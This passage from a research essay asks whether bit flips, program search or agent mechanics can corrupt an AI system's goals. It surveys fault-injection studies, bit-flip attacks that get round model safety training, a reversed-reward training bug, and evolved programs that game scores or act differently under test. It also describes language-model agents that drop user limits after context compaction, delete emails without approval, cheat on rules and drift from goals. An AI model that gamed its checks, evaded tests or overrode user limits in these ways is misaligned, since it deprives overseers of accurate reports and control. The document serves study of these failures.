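Armstrong suggested restricting the search to realistic choices. Twenty-five yes-or-no decisions about the future give 2²⁵ worlds, or about 33 million, few enough that a marketing world is unlikely to be among them. The decisions must not include switching on an AI that optimises for the inspectors' approval. One reader objected that nobody can search through whole universes. Armstrong answered that the same problem arises if people ask an AI to simulate the consequences of a single choice and then approve it after a glance.

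A later critic of such designs compared two ways of raising a boy who misbehaves at school. In one, his mother gets him to care about working hard; in the other, about doing whatever she would judge to be hard work. At first both boys behave well. Then the second boy notices that his mother is attracted to the gym teacher and unconsciously gives higher marks to plans that involve the gym, so he spends more time there. As he gets cleverer, he finds more of these errors, and eventually he looks only for plans that exploit them, without ever interfering with her judgement itself.

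The critic connected this to the optimiser's curse, in which the highest-rated option tends to be overrated. Suppose every warehouse plan is really worth 50 points, and the scoring code makes random errors with a standard deviation of 10. If the errors follow a bell curve, the winner among three plans will on average score about 8 points too high, the winner among a thousand 32 points, and the winner among a million 49. The critic considered the curse tolerable for a person choosing among a few research projects but disastrous for an AI that searches every possible plan. Flaws that a plan can exploit are much worse than random errors. The warehouse program that lists one parcel four hundred times gains 4,000 points from a double-counting bug, and a wide enough search will find that program even without a daemon.

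## Fault experiments: what random corruption does to running programs

Corruption through memory is easier to test than corruption through the answer, because engineers who study hardware faults damage running programs on purpose and record what happens. Radiation and ageing chips can flip a stored bit from 0 to 1 or back, and the experiments measure how often such errors matter. A flipped bit affects the rest of the machine much as a stray write from a candidate program would, so these experiments are the nearest direct test of the claim that accidental damage makes a program crash.

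The experimenter first runs the program undamaged and saves its output. The next step is to flip one bit in a register (a small store inside the processor), in memory or in an instruction, run the program again and compare the outputs. The run then falls into one of four classes:

- No effect: the output matches the saved one.
- Crash: the program stops with an error.
- Hang: the program is still running when a time limit expires.
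- Silent corruption: the program finishes normally, but its output is wrong.

The damaged program in these experiments corresponds to the parent agent, because the question is what happens to the agent after something damages it.

### Eight programs on three chips

In *BitIR*, Dunlavy, Papka and Lan (2026) tested eight programs on graphics processors (GPUs) from NVIDIA, Intel and AMD. The programs included a machine-learning routine, an image-processing routine and one that rotates a matrix. The researchers flipped every bit of every eligible value, one bit per run, whereas many fault studies sample a few locations. This took about 141,000 flips on each chip. Each run had 200 seconds to finish, and undamaged runs averaged less than 35 seconds.

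The researchers inserted each flip into the program's code before the manufacturer's software translated it for the chip, so all three chips received the same fault. The altered code repeats the flip whenever that line runs, so the fault is more like a damaged instruction than a single stray write.

If each program counts in proportion to its number of flips, the results are:

| Chip | No effect | Silent corruption | Crash or hang |
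|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100 | 40% | 48% | 12% |
| Intel Max 1550 | 72% | 21% | 7% |
| AMD MI250X | 6% | 49% | 45% |

Silent corruption was more common than crashes and hangs on all three chips, by four to one on NVIDIA's and three to one on Intel's. Most programs in the collection check their own results, so they flagged some of these errors. Wrong output with no error flag made up 16.3 per cent of runs on the NVIDIA chip, 14.5 per cent on Intel's and 12.5 per cent on AMD's. Even by this stricter count, silent corruption was more common than crashes and hangs on the NVIDIA and Intel chips.

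These figures don't give a general crash rate, because only 10.4 per cent of the flips had the same outcome on all three chips. In one encoding program, 53 per cent of flips had no effect on the NVIDIA chip, while 93 per cent stopped the program on the AMD chip.

The matrix program shows why damage so often goes unnoticed. It mostly moves numbers between positions, so a damaged address usually points to another location the program is allowed to use. About 94 per cent of flips in its addresses led to silent corruption on two of the chips, although 79 per cent caused a failure on the NVIDIA chip. The warehouse planner's unprotected memory would allow even more accesses to wrong addresses.

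One incident does fit the crash-first argument. While Dunlavy and colleagues were running their tests on the Aurora supercomputer, damaged programs took whole sections of the machine offline because of a previously unknown defect in Intel's GPU software. The failure was so obvious that the supercomputer's operators contacted the researchers, found the defect and fixed it. The Intel results in the table come from after the repair.

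### Damaged code and damaged data

The effect of a random bit flip depends heavily on where it lands. Vinciguerra, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *CHAOS*, ran eight small programs on a simulated processor and flipped randomly chosen bits in its caches and main memory, using samples of up to 16,587 faults. Flips in the instruction cache, which holds the code about to run, nearly always caused a crash, and flips in the data caches usually did. Flips in main memory very rarely caused a crash and otherwise either had no effect or silently corrupted the output. Crashes were rare there partly because main memory is large, so a random flip seldom hits anything vital.

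A goal record is data in main memory, where corruption caused the fewest crashes in these experiments. The crash-first argument therefore applies better to damage to the planner's running code than to damage to its stored weights.

Vinciguerra and colleagues suggest detecting silent corruption by watching the processor's activity counters, which record events such as executed instructions. In the sorting program, some faults in the data cache changed these counters by an average of more than 80,000 per cent, even though the program finished without crashing. But faults in main memory changed them by less than 1 per cent in most programs. A planner with −10 in cell 0 does almost the same calculations as before, so the counters would probably not reveal the change.

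### The same experiment on the warehouse planner

Testing a flip of each bit in the warehouse planner's memory would take 80,000 runs. Exactly three of those flips would reverse a goal, because each weight has one leading bit that determines its sign. In cell 0, flipping that bit turns 10 into −118, while the other seven flips leave the weight positive, at values from 2 to 74.

The search loop contains 16,000 bits. On the NVIDIA chip, 12 per cent of flips overall caused a failure. At that rate, flipping each bit in the loop once would produce 1,920 failures and three reversed goals, a ratio of 640 to 1. If nearly every flip stopped the planner, as in the simulated instruction cache, the ratio would be about 5,000 to 1.

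The experiments count against the claim that damage normally crashes a program. But even if most damage doesn't cause a crash, crashes could still greatly outnumber goal switches, and the crash-first argument depends only on that weaker claim.

The published shares cannot show whether the weaker claim is true, because the studies would record the three reversed goals as silent corruption, along with thousands of trivial errors. A planner that orders one roll of tape too many and a planner that holds back every parcel would both fall into this category, since both finish normally with the wrong output. The programs in these studies also have no goals to switch, so a bit flip that damages a matrix rotation will not make the program work towards something else.

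### Language models with damaged weights

A language model is a better test in this respect because it can do many things competently. It stores what it has learned in billions of numbers called weights, and has no separate goal record.

In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) flipped single bits in three small models from 2023 and 2024 while the models answered questions from 13 standard tests. Some flips changed a stored weight and others changed an intermediate result. The researchers repeated each question ten times with the fault in a random place. Averaged over the three models, flips in the weights lowered accuracy by no more than 2 percentage points on any multiple-choice test. The largest loss was on a programming test, where accuracy fell from 42.4 to 37.4 per cent.

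Some of this resilience comes from the models' structure. A model passes its intermediate results through about 30 layers, and the later layers partly correct errors from earlier ones. When Huang and colleagues damaged intermediate results in the last three or four layers, accuracy fell further, because few layers remained to correct the errors.

Averages like these can hide rare disasters. In an experiment in *Rotated Robustness* (2026), random errors flipped about three in every 10,000 bits of a small model's weights. The model stayed close to normal in most of the 500 trials, but in 26 (5.2 per cent) it became catastrophically bad at predicting text. In some of those cases, a single flip could reproduce the collapse. This outcome is closer to the planner with scrambled scoring code than to a goal switch, because a collapsed model has lost its competence.

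One result looks more like redirection. After some faults, the DeepSeek model answered in Chinese instead of English. The two languages dominate its training data, so the flip only had to switch the model to a skill it already had. A stray write to cell 0 works similarly. But switching languages is not the same as switching goals, because an answer in Chinese may serve the same purpose as one in English.

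Other studies of damaged language models seldom look for new aims. *From Token Changes to Task Failures* (2026) lists the measures used in representative studies, mostly accuracy, skill at predicting text, or whether the output changed. The measure closest to a change of aims is the success rate of an attack on a model's safety training, but the attackers deliberately chose which bits to flip.

Choosing which bits to flip makes a large difference. *LM-Fix* (2025), a paper on detecting and repairing such errors, cites attacks that got round a model's safety training by flipping as few as 5 to 25 bits. A model with seven billion 16-bit weights contains 112 billion bits. Picking out one of them takes about 37 bits of information, and picking out five takes about 180. Random damage will almost never hit a set that works unless a vast number of different sets would work equally well.

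*Understanding the fundamentals of attacks* (Dullien, 2016) calls a computer's state "sane" if it corresponds to one that the program's designers intended and "weird" if it does not. Dullien points out that a program in a weird state usually keeps running without detecting it. The program merely fails if every weird state it can reach ends in an error or returns to a harmless sane state, but someone can steer it if their later inputs can take it through weird states to a result that the designers meant to prevent.

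Fault experiments don't supply such inputs, so the outcome shares measure only how programs fail. They are weaker evidence about candidate programs chosen by a search, because those programs are not random and may run on a machine that an earlier candidate has damaged.

### Errors that remain after the crashes

Silent errors also occur in ordinary use. Facebook's *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale* (2021) describes the problem across hundreds of thousands of machines. In its main example, defective processors caused rows to go missing from a database. Tracing such an error to its source can take months. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports on GPUs with similar defects in the production training of language models.

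According to the blog of SIGARCH, a group for computer architects, large cloud companies find about one such fault per thousand devices and attribute them to manufacturing defects. Chip makers aim for no more than 100 defective parts per million in commercial products, so the observed rate is about ten times the target. Part of the reason is that factories catch chips that fail openly and customers soon replace chips that crash, but a chip that occasionally gives a wrong answer can stay in service for a long time.

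The same selection would apply to damaged agents. Suppose 1,000 bit flips a year hit a company's planners, with outcomes in the same proportions as on the NVIDIA chip. About 120 would stop a planner, and the operators would restart it from a clean copy. Another 480 would corrupt a planner silently. If the company's checks found half of those, 240 undetected errors would remain at the end of the year. An engineer who then inspected the working planners would find silent errors and no crashes.

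The odds of a reversed goal when damage occurs therefore differ from the odds among the agents still running. Damage causes 640 crashes for every reversed goal, but operators repair the crashed planners, while the planner with the reversed goal keeps working until somebody notices what it is doing, so the time to detection matters as much as the rarity of reversals.

### A reversed sign in a real training run

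In one well-documented case, a very small change did invert what a system was optimising. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained versions of OpenAI's language model GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a chosen style, such as a positive tone. People picked the best of four continuations, a second model learned to predict their choices, and the training used its predictions as a reward. The quantity to maximise was

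R = r − β log(π/ρ)

Here *r* is the predicted human rating of a continuation, π is the probability that the model in training gives that continuation, and ρ is the probability that the original model gave it. The second term penalizes the model in training for moving away from the original model's natural language, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

While reorganising their code, the researchers introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. They write that this would usually have produced incoherent text, presumably because a reversed *R* also rewards unnatural language. But the same bug reversed the sign of the penalty as well, so the two reversals cancelled out in that term. In effect, the training maximised

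−r − β log(π/ρ)

which calls for the worst possible rating in natural language. The people doing the rating had instructions to give very low marks to sexually explicit text. The model quickly learned to write nothing else, however innocent the opening passage was. The researchers remarked that the result was "not gibberish but maximally bad output".

This is a real example of the sign problem illustrated by the warehouse planner's −10. Training still worked, so the model became good at the opposite of what its designers wanted. This supports the earlier objection that switching goals may take very few extra bits when a system represents its goal as a signed number.

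The case gives little evidence of how often such a switch happens by accident. A programmer's mistake caused it, with no search subprocess involved, and the model acquired its new behaviour through further training. If the bug had reversed only the reward, it would probably have produced a broken model.

The bug didn't stop the training either. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only after it had finished. They suggested that a version of the Andon cord, which Toyota's factory workers pull to stop the production line, could have let anyone rating the text halt the training.

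## Program search and artificial evolution: what selected programs did to their hosts

Fault experiments damage a program at random and record the result. A program search also keeps the programs that score well and builds new ones from them. If a program raises its score by harming its host, the search will keep it and run its descendants, even if chance alone would rarely repeat the harm. Researchers have run such searches since the 1970s, and some have described what the surviving programs did to their hosts.

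### EURISKO's credit system

*EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes a program that looked for new concepts in fields such as mathematics, war games and chip design, and wrote new heuristics, or rules of thumb for finding more concepts. EURISKO stored everything it knew in records called units, so a heuristic had the same form as a weapon or a mathematical operation. Each unit had a usefulness rating of up to 1,000 and a note of its creator, which could be a person or a heuristic. The heuristics could read and change these records and had full access to EURISKO's code.

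Credit for a discovery worked roughly as follows:

1. A heuristic proposes a conjecture, and EURISKO records the heuristic as its discoverer.
2. EURISKO tests the conjecture and rates it.
3. If the conjecture gets a high rating, the heuristics listed as its discoverers gain credit.
4. When several heuristics could help with a task, EURISKO prefers the higher-rated ones, other things being equal, so a heuristic with more credit tends to run more often.

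One of the first heuristics that EURISKO wrote, H59, interfered between the second and third steps. Whenever a new conjecture got a high rating, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Its rating soon reached 999. Lenat's team was excited and examined H59, but they understood the trick only after watching it run.

Lenat found this kind of cheating particularly hard to prevent because the heuristics could also change any safeguard he added to the code. He finally set aside a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the system could not modify.

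This was corruption through the score, which H59 achieved by editing the list EURISKO used to assign credit. Any heuristic could edit that list, whereas AIXItl would require a proof that a program does not overrate itself. H59 changed which heuristic got credit for a good conjecture but not what counted as good, so it did not cause a goal switch. A heuristic that rewrote the code for rating conjectures would have come closer to causing one, and nothing prevented that before the repair.

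Lenat describes another strange heuristic, which called for EURISKO to delete all machine-made heuristics on the grounds that they were terrible. EURISKO had made this heuristic itself and deleted it among the first, which ended the problem. If EURISKO had deleted the heuristics in a different order, it could have lost much of what it had learned.

### EURISKO's changes to its own code

Lenat also stored EURISKO's control code in units so that the program could improve it, but he reports that its changes always resulted in bugs. This is direct evidence for part of the crash-first argument, because even changes meant to improve the code broke it.

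In a more destructive failure, EURISKO corrupted its host's memory and caused a breakdown. The program had units for two tests in the programming language Lisp, EQ and EQUAL. EQ is faster but stricter, and EURISKO learned to save time by using it wherever it would work. It then examined the cases in which the two tests disagree and arrived at the concept of an atom, a basic element of Lisp. With this concept, it could overwrite data that Lisp attaches to atoms, and so "destroy its environment". Lenat found it hard to stop this from happening again.

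Lenat compared a large program to a structure in unstable equilibrium, in which almost any random change causes an error. But he noticed that when EURISKO changed functions he had divided into units, the changes made sense almost every time. Each slot in a unit held a short piece of code with a known purpose and format, so EURISKO could replace the piece with another of the same kind.

The odds of a crash therefore depend on how a system stores its code. If the warehouse planner kept its goals in labelled slots and let candidate programs edit them, many edits would produce a valid new goal. Designers who want a planner that can improve itself have a reason to store its code this way, but doing so removes some of the protection that fragile code provides.

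EURISKO also found loopholes that its users wanted. It designed fleets for a war game in which a hit reduced a ship's crew to the next lower power of ten, for example from 370 to 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship. Its fleets won national tournaments in 1981 and 1982. Lenat was happy with these loopholes because he wanted to win, and whether a program has earned its score depends on what its designers wanted the score to measure.

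### Paying sub-programs for their work

Protecting the list of discoverers stops a heuristic from editing it, but the system still needs a way to decide how much credit each contributor deserves. Baum and Durdanovic's Hayek machine, named after the economist Friedrich Hayek, uses a market to do this. Somers (2010), in *Compuchemical Economies*, places their 2000 paper among attempts to build a minimal model of a productive market. Researchers use such models to study which ways of handling property and payment keep a market stable and which make it degrade.

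In the Hayek machine, sub-programs bid for the right to work on a problem. The winner pays its bid to the previous owner, works on the problem, and collects any reward the outside world pays while it owns the problem. It then sells the problem to the next winner. Sub-programs cannot create money, so any payment to one must come from another or from the outside world.

Suppose the warehouse pays 100 points for a delivered parcel. Program A buys the job for 20 points, loads a cart and sells the job to program B for 60. B drives the cart to the door and collects the 100. A and B each gain 40 and A's seller gets 20, which adds up to the 100 points the warehouse paid.

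If program C behaves like H59 and does no useful work, it can buy the job for 60 and resell it for 60, but it gains nothing. If everyone on a list of contributors received the full 100 points instead, C could get them just by adding its name.

These rules address unearned credit inside the system, but they do not correct a reward that is wrong from the start. If the warehouse simulator counts a parcel twice, B collects 200 points and can pay A more, so the market rewards the whole chain of programs that led to the error. The rules also assume that no program can edit the record of how much each program owns. On a machine without isolation, a program could increase its own balance in that record.

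### Parasites in Tierra

Ray's *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* describes Tierra, a system that does not score its programs. The programs share a memory with room for about 60,000 instructions and take turns running. Those that copy themselves leave more descendants, and mutation changes some of the copies. Ray, a biologist, wrote the first program, which had 80 instructions and could only copy itself.

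Programs in Tierra find code by matching patterns. A jump instruction is followed by a short pattern such as 0001. The system looks nearby for the opposite pattern, 1110, and continues execution from there. Each program can write only to its own memory, but it can read and execute its neighbours' code.

The first parasites exploited this difference. One had only 45 instructions and no code for copying, so it could not reproduce by itself. When it called for a copying routine, the system found the matching pattern in an 80-instruction neighbour and ran the neighbour's routine to copy the parasite. If copying time is proportional to length, a 45-instruction program can make almost 1.8 copies in the time an 80-instruction program takes to make one. Ray writes that parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions of a run.

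Ray let the evolution continue because he wanted to study it. Programs immune to the parasites appeared, followed by parasites that got around the immunity. Later, "hyper-parasites" took over the parasites' processors and used them to make copies of themselves.

The parasites gained influence without supplying the code they needed to reproduce, and none of them wrote to forbidden memory. Write protection is therefore only part of isolation. In the warehouse, a candidate program might be unable to write to the library directly but still be able to call the planner's routine for adding programs to it. If that routine has write permission and doesn't check who called it, the candidate can add itself without winning.

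Ray isolated Tierra's programs from the real computer much more carefully than from each other. They ran on a simulated computer with its own instruction set, so the real machine treated them only as data. He feared that self-copying programs that evolved on a real machine could be very difficult to remove.

He also doubted that ordinary machine code could evolve much, because almost no possible program in it works and a mutation almost always breaks one that does. Tierra's language has only 32 instructions, each encoded in five bits, so any five bits form a valid instruction. This agrees with Lenat's experience that random changes to ordinary code mostly cause failures, but that researchers can design code in which many changes leave a working program.

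### Scores that evolved programs did not earn

Most evolutionary searches have a scoring rule, called a fitness function. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of evolved programs that surprised the people running them.

Two of the accounts concern GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by changing them at random and keeping the versions that pass the most tests. In one, researchers gave it a faulty sorting program and tested whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which contains no numbers out of order. In the other, researchers limited how much processor time a program could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever, since sleeping uses no processor time. The timer that protects a planner from endless loops therefore has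 to measure elapsed time as well as processor time.

One experiment comes closer to damaging a goal system. The score measured the difference between a program's output and the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores. The researchers inspected these programs by hand and found that they were still broken. One had deleted all the files of correct output, and the test code gave full marks when a file was missing.

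The deletion corrupted the search through both memory and the score, because it outlasted the program that caused it and changed the score of every program that ran afterwards. Once every program had a perfect score, the search could no longer tell good programs from bad, much like the warehouse planner with scrambled scoring code, but it did not gain a new goal. Selection didn't need to favour the deletion, which gave the program responsible no advantage over the others. A single accident was enough, because the system responded to a missing file by giving every program a perfect score.

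The researchers in these cases closed the loopholes by changing the scoring rule or forbidding certain actions, and the search eventually produced working repairs.

A numerical error caused similar trouble in a 1997 experiment, in which Robert Feldt was evolving software to control the brakes that stop a plane on an aircraft carrier. He expected slow progress and became suspicious when nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. The evolved software applied so much force that the number became too large for the simulator to store and rolled over to zero. The simulator then calculated that the landing had put no stress on the plane or the pilot.

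### A crash that won games

A crash can help a program if it happens to a competitor, but the crash-first argument treats a crash only as the end of a search. In a 1997 class at the University of Texas at Austin, students entered programs in a tournament of five-in-a-row on an unlimited board. One entry was an evolved neural network that could choose squares at enormous distances. Its opponents enlarged their stored boards to include the distant square, ran out of memory, crashed and lost. Evolution favored this opening move because it won so often.

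The network could not write to its opponents' memory. It only sent them a legal move, and their own code crashed when processing it. If the warehouse planner held contests between candidate programs and counted a crash as a loss, it would reward any program whose output crashed the others. If the planner read the winner's plan with the same fragile code those programs used, the winner could crash the planner too.

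### Programs that behaved differently under test

Charles Ofria used Avida, a later system of self-copying programs, to study how such programs cope with harmful mutations. To keep them from evolving to reproduce faster, he paused the system after each mutation and measured the mutated program's reproduction speed in a separate test environment. He removed any that reproduced faster than their parents.

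The programs' reproduction speeds stayed constant at first and then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The programs had evolved to stop reproducing when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and then reproduced quickly in the main environment.

Ofria gave the test the same random inputs as the main environment, but the programs kept improving. Programs in Avida run faster if they perform certain calculations, and some had evolved to perform them only at random. A program that did so half the time had an even chance of seeming slow in the test, and afterwards half of its copies could still benefit from the extra speed. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking how fast each family of programs reproduced in the main environment and removing any that became faster than its ancestors.

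Ofria had removed every fast program that seemed fast in the test, so the only fast programs left were ones that seemed slow in it. The programs had no knowledge of the test and no aims to hide. The same could happen with the warehouse's forecasting program. If the planner searches through many forecasters and rejects those that do badly on past weeks, it will keep some that do well only on past weeks. Ofria's final remedy suggests that the planner should also keep measuring a forecaster after installing it.

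### Changes to the search itself

Some systems let candidate programs influence how the search continues. Schmidhuber's Optimal Ordered Problem Solver allows this within limits, and so did some evolutionary experiments in which the programs' mutation rates could evolve. In those experiments, evolution turned mutation off entirely, although researchers had expected evolving mutation rates to improve the results.

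Most mutations are harmful. A program that never mutates has offspring as good as itself, while its rivals' offspring are worse on average, so in the short run the unchanging programs take over. After that, the search can't improve because it no longer produces new variants.

A related effect appeared in early attempts to evolve computer programs. The programs kept getting longer, and most of the extra code did nothing, so a random change was more likely to hit that code and leave the rest intact. Lehman and colleagues write that evolution can have an "agenda" of its own, favouring programs that survive change over programs that do the task better. Selection for survival made the search slower and less effective but did not turn it towards a different task.

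### Self-copying programs from random code

Ray supplied Tierra with its first self-copying program. Other researchers have found that such programs can arise without a designer. According to *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025), John Koza noticed that random search could find self-copying programs in Lisp.

In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues studied this in several simple programming languages. Their main experiment began with a "soup" of 131,072 programs, each made of 64 random bytes, and had no scoring rule. In each round, or epoch, the system joined programs into random pairs, ran each pair as one program, and separated the halves again. A running pair could read and overwrite any byte in either half. The language's ten instructions could move two pointers, copy a byte from one pointer's position to the other's, add or subtract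 1, and repeat a loop.

In 40 per cent of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over the soup within about 16,000 epochs. One of these programs used a loop to copy itself into its partner one byte at a time. The loop wrote the copy backwards, but the copy still worked because the program was a palindrome. The researchers detected takeovers by measuring how well the soup compressed, since a soup full of copies compresses much better than random bytes.

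They then tried to find out where these programs came from:

| Kind of run | Share of runs with a takeover |
|---|---|
| Random start, about 16,000 epochs | 40% |
| Random start, 128 epochs | 0.3% |
| One hand-written self-copying program added, 128 epochs | 22% |
| No mutation and a fixed pattern of pairings, about 16,000 epochs | about 50% |

Few runs had a takeover within 128 epochs, so the initial random bytes seldom contained a successful self-copying program. Takeovers were at least as common without mutation. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that most self-copying programs arose because programs modified themselves and each other.

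The figures still suggest that chance alone can find such programs fairly quickly. Three takeovers occurred in the short runs, which contained 131 million random programs in total. If a random self-copying program takes over as often as the hand-written one, about 14 of the 131 million, or roughly one in 10 million, could copy themselves. A long run executes about a billion pairs, and at that rate a billion new random programs would contain about a hundred self-copying ones. *BFF* (2026), a later study of the same language, acknowledges Vassilis Papadopoulos for drawing attention to how quickly randomness finds self-copying programs.

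How readily self-copying programs arise depends heavily on the language. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also tried SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction. The shortest self-copying program they managed to write in it was 60 bytes long, and in a modified version they needed 25 bytes, or 200 bits. None arose in either version, even after billions of executions, although they often took over when the researchers added one by hand. In a version of the language Forth, where a single byte can copy itself, nearly every run had a takeover within 1,000 epochs. These results support the crash-first argument's assumption that a search is unlikely to find a harmful program if even the shortest one is long. They also show how much shorter that program can be in another language.

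Correct scoring would not prevent this kind of spread, because it can happen without a score. The warehouse planner could prevent it by clearing the workspace after each candidate program runs. If it left old code there and let new programs run it, self-copying programs could gradually fill the workspace. The planner would then find fewer useful plans, but its goals would not change.

### Crashes, unearned scores and goal switches

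The cases from EURISKO, Tierra and the digital-evolution experiments include twelve distinct kinds of outcome:

| Outcome | Number | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Unearned score or influence | 7 | H59; Tierra's parasites; Avida's test; empty lists; sleeping programs; deleted answers; aircraft brakes |
| Breakdown of the host | 1 | EURISKO overwriting Lisp's data |
| Host kept running but worked worse | 2 | Bugs in EURISKO's control code; mutation turned off |
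| Crash of a competitor | 1 | Five-in-a-row |
| Harmful program removed itself | 1 | EURISKO's rule against machine-made heuristics |
| Goal switch | 0 | |

The classification involves some judgement, because the deleted answers also ruined the scoring, and some of the bugs in EURISKO's control code may have stopped it. The self-copying programs in *Computational Life* are not in the table because their soup had no task for them to harm.

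The table lists far more unearned scores than crashes, but it is poor evidence of how often each happens. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for surprising stories, received 90 submissions and chose 32 anecdotes for what they called a "greatest hits" collection. A program that lands planes with impossible force makes a better story than one that stops with an error message. Lehman and colleagues also point out that scientific papers usually present the final successful experiment as if it were the only one. They mention that Tierra produced its complex ecology the first time it ran without crashing, but nobody counted the earlier crashes.

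The absence of goal switches is equally weak evidence. Even if the twelve outcomes were a fair sample, a true rate of 22 per cent would produce no goal switches in twelve about 5 per cent of the time. Most of these systems also had no goal system that a program could capture. Tierra has no scoring rule. GenProg applies one to programs, but it does not plan or use the rule to choose actions in the world. A program that changed the rule would change GenProg's test without making GenProg an agent with a different aim.

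EURISKO is the best comparison, because it chose its own tasks, rated its discoveries and could rewrite the code that did both, as some language-model agents now can. But Lenat checked its fleet-design runs about every twelve hours of computing time, removing heuristics he considered invalid and rewarding those he liked. He may therefore have removed some harmful heuristics before their effects became clear.

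The story of H59 also depends on Lenat's own brief account, and it has changed in retelling. Lenat wrote that H59 claimed credit for conjectures, while a LessWrong wiki page describes a heuristic that claimed to have created other useful heuristics. For decades, few people could examine the program. In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, White_Flame describes finding the code in a public archive in 2023, and another programmer has since run EURISKO with almost no changes. Researchers could now run it many times without Lenat's daily corrections and count every crash and every strange heuristic.

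## Language-model agents that start sub-agents or rewrite their own code

Many of today's agents are built around a language model and don't work through lists of short programs as the warehouse planner does. Ordinary software sends the model a text that begins with the agent's instructions, and the model writes a continuation. If the continuation contains a request for an action, such as opening a file or running a command, the software carries it out and adds the result to the text. The software then sends the longer text back to the model, which continues it again. This growing text is the agent's context.

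A sub-agent is a second loop of this kind, which the parent agent starts for part of the work. *SemaClaw* (2026), a paper on personal AI agents, describes a setup in which the parent gives the sub-agent its task in ordinary language and receives only the result, without the reasoning behind it. The parent's context therefore stays short even when the sub-agent's work is long.

The warehouse planner stores its goal record apart from the output of its candidate programs, but a language-model agent keeps its task and the sub-agent's answer in one text. Its next step depends on all of that text, so a misleading answer can affect the parent agent as much as a change to its instructions would. This is corruption through the answer, since it requires no stray write.

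Developers train models to give the opening instructions, called the system prompt, priority over later text, but the strength of this learned tendency varies greatly between models. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) gave agents a system prompt to maximise profit, followed by a message to minimise emissions. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini kept to the system prompt in every run, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently followed the later message.

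### The part of the goal in the weights

Training also shapes what such an agent pursues, and its effects are stored in the model's weights. These include the tendency to follow instructions at all, and preferences such as protecting people's privacy. A sub-agent's answer adds words to the context but doesn't change the weights, so if the operators delete the context and start again, they have the same model as before.

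*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) suggests that an agent's strongly held values are harder to shift than its adherence to instructions. The three models tested readily broke instructions that conflicted with values such as security and privacy, but resisted pressure to give up those values. The same values also made the agents easier to steer, because a code comment raising an invented security concern could lead an agent to disregard its system prompt.

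### A summary that drops a condition

Suppose a language-model agent runs the warehouse. The manager tells it to get all the late parcels out today, and to keep carts out of aisle 4 until she says the shelf repair is finished. After some hours, the context approaches the longest text the model can read. In a step called compaction, the software has the model summarize the text, deletes the original and continues from the summary. The summary reads: "Task: get the late parcels out today. 40 done, 12 left, all in aisle 4." This is accurate but omits the instruction to keep carts out of aisle 4, so the agent sends one in.

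A subprocess wrote the summary as the agent had asked, and the summary replaced the only text that contained the manager's condition. The result is similar to erasing the warehouse planner's penalty for collisions.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, observed this with an agent that managed an email inbox. They asked it to suggest emails to delete and added "don't act until I tell you to". In 100 sessions the agent deleted nothing before compaction. When the researchers sent a message such as "continue" after compaction, the agent deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. The summary omitted the condition in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those, or 37 per cent. It did so in 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the condition. Repeating the condition after the summary reduced sessions with deletions from 30 to 13, so the omission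 was probably not the only cause. In one session the summary also changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional emails and spam.

In a broader test, Wang and colleagues inserted 15 different conditions into long conversations and work records. The methods they tried for shortening the text kept 17 per cent of the conditions on average. When a separate program extracted the conditions and attached them to each new summary, more than 90 per cent remained. As with Schmidhuber's protected library, the important text bypasses the process that might damage it.

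Most of those summaries came from small or open models. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, tested larger ones on tasks that take hours. One task was to rebuild an existing program under three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and don't build on the original in any other way. Although the summary prompt explicitly included a request for constraints that should persist, GPT-5.3-Codex left out an average of 2.73 of the three rules per summary, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6. Because each summary drew on the one before, the losses grew from about one rule at the first compaction to nearly two by the tenth.

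In 44 real coding sessions, summaries lost 6 per cent of the users' requests for features but 37 per cent of their instructions about what to leave alone. An agent can often recover a feature request from the half-finished work on disk, but nothing on disk records what it was told not to touch. Compaction mostly removes limits, whereas a random write to the warehouse's goal record is about as likely to raise a penalty as to lower one.

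GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored about the same however often compaction happened, so these agents stayed competent while parts of their instructions disappeared. But lost rules did not explain why agents cheated, because Salle and colleagues found that the cheating began before the first compaction. They suggest that cheating may instead cause rules to be lost, since an agent that is already breaking a rule has little reason to include it in a summary.

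### Goal drift

An agent can also move away from its goal while the instruction is still in its context, which researchers call goal drift. Arike, Donoway and colleagues measured it in *Technical Report* (2025), using a simulated investment firm with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini as portfolio managers. The system prompt gave the agent one of two goals, to maximise profit or to minimise the emissions of the companies it invested in. Each stock suited only one goal. For 30 simulated quarters, the agent received emails and news containing arguments for the other goal, but no order to switch.

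The drift score compares two runs:

drift = φ_b − φ_e

Here φ_b is the share of the available budget that the agent invests in line with its goal when it is not under pressure, and φ_e is the share under pressure. If the share falls from 80 to 60 per cent, the score is 0.2. The highest possible score is 1, and a negative result counts as 0.

When the prompt simply stated the goal, the agents with a profit goal scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and those with an emissions goal scored between 0.25 and 0.37. A more forceful prompt, which said this was the agent's only goal, greatly reduced drift in every case.

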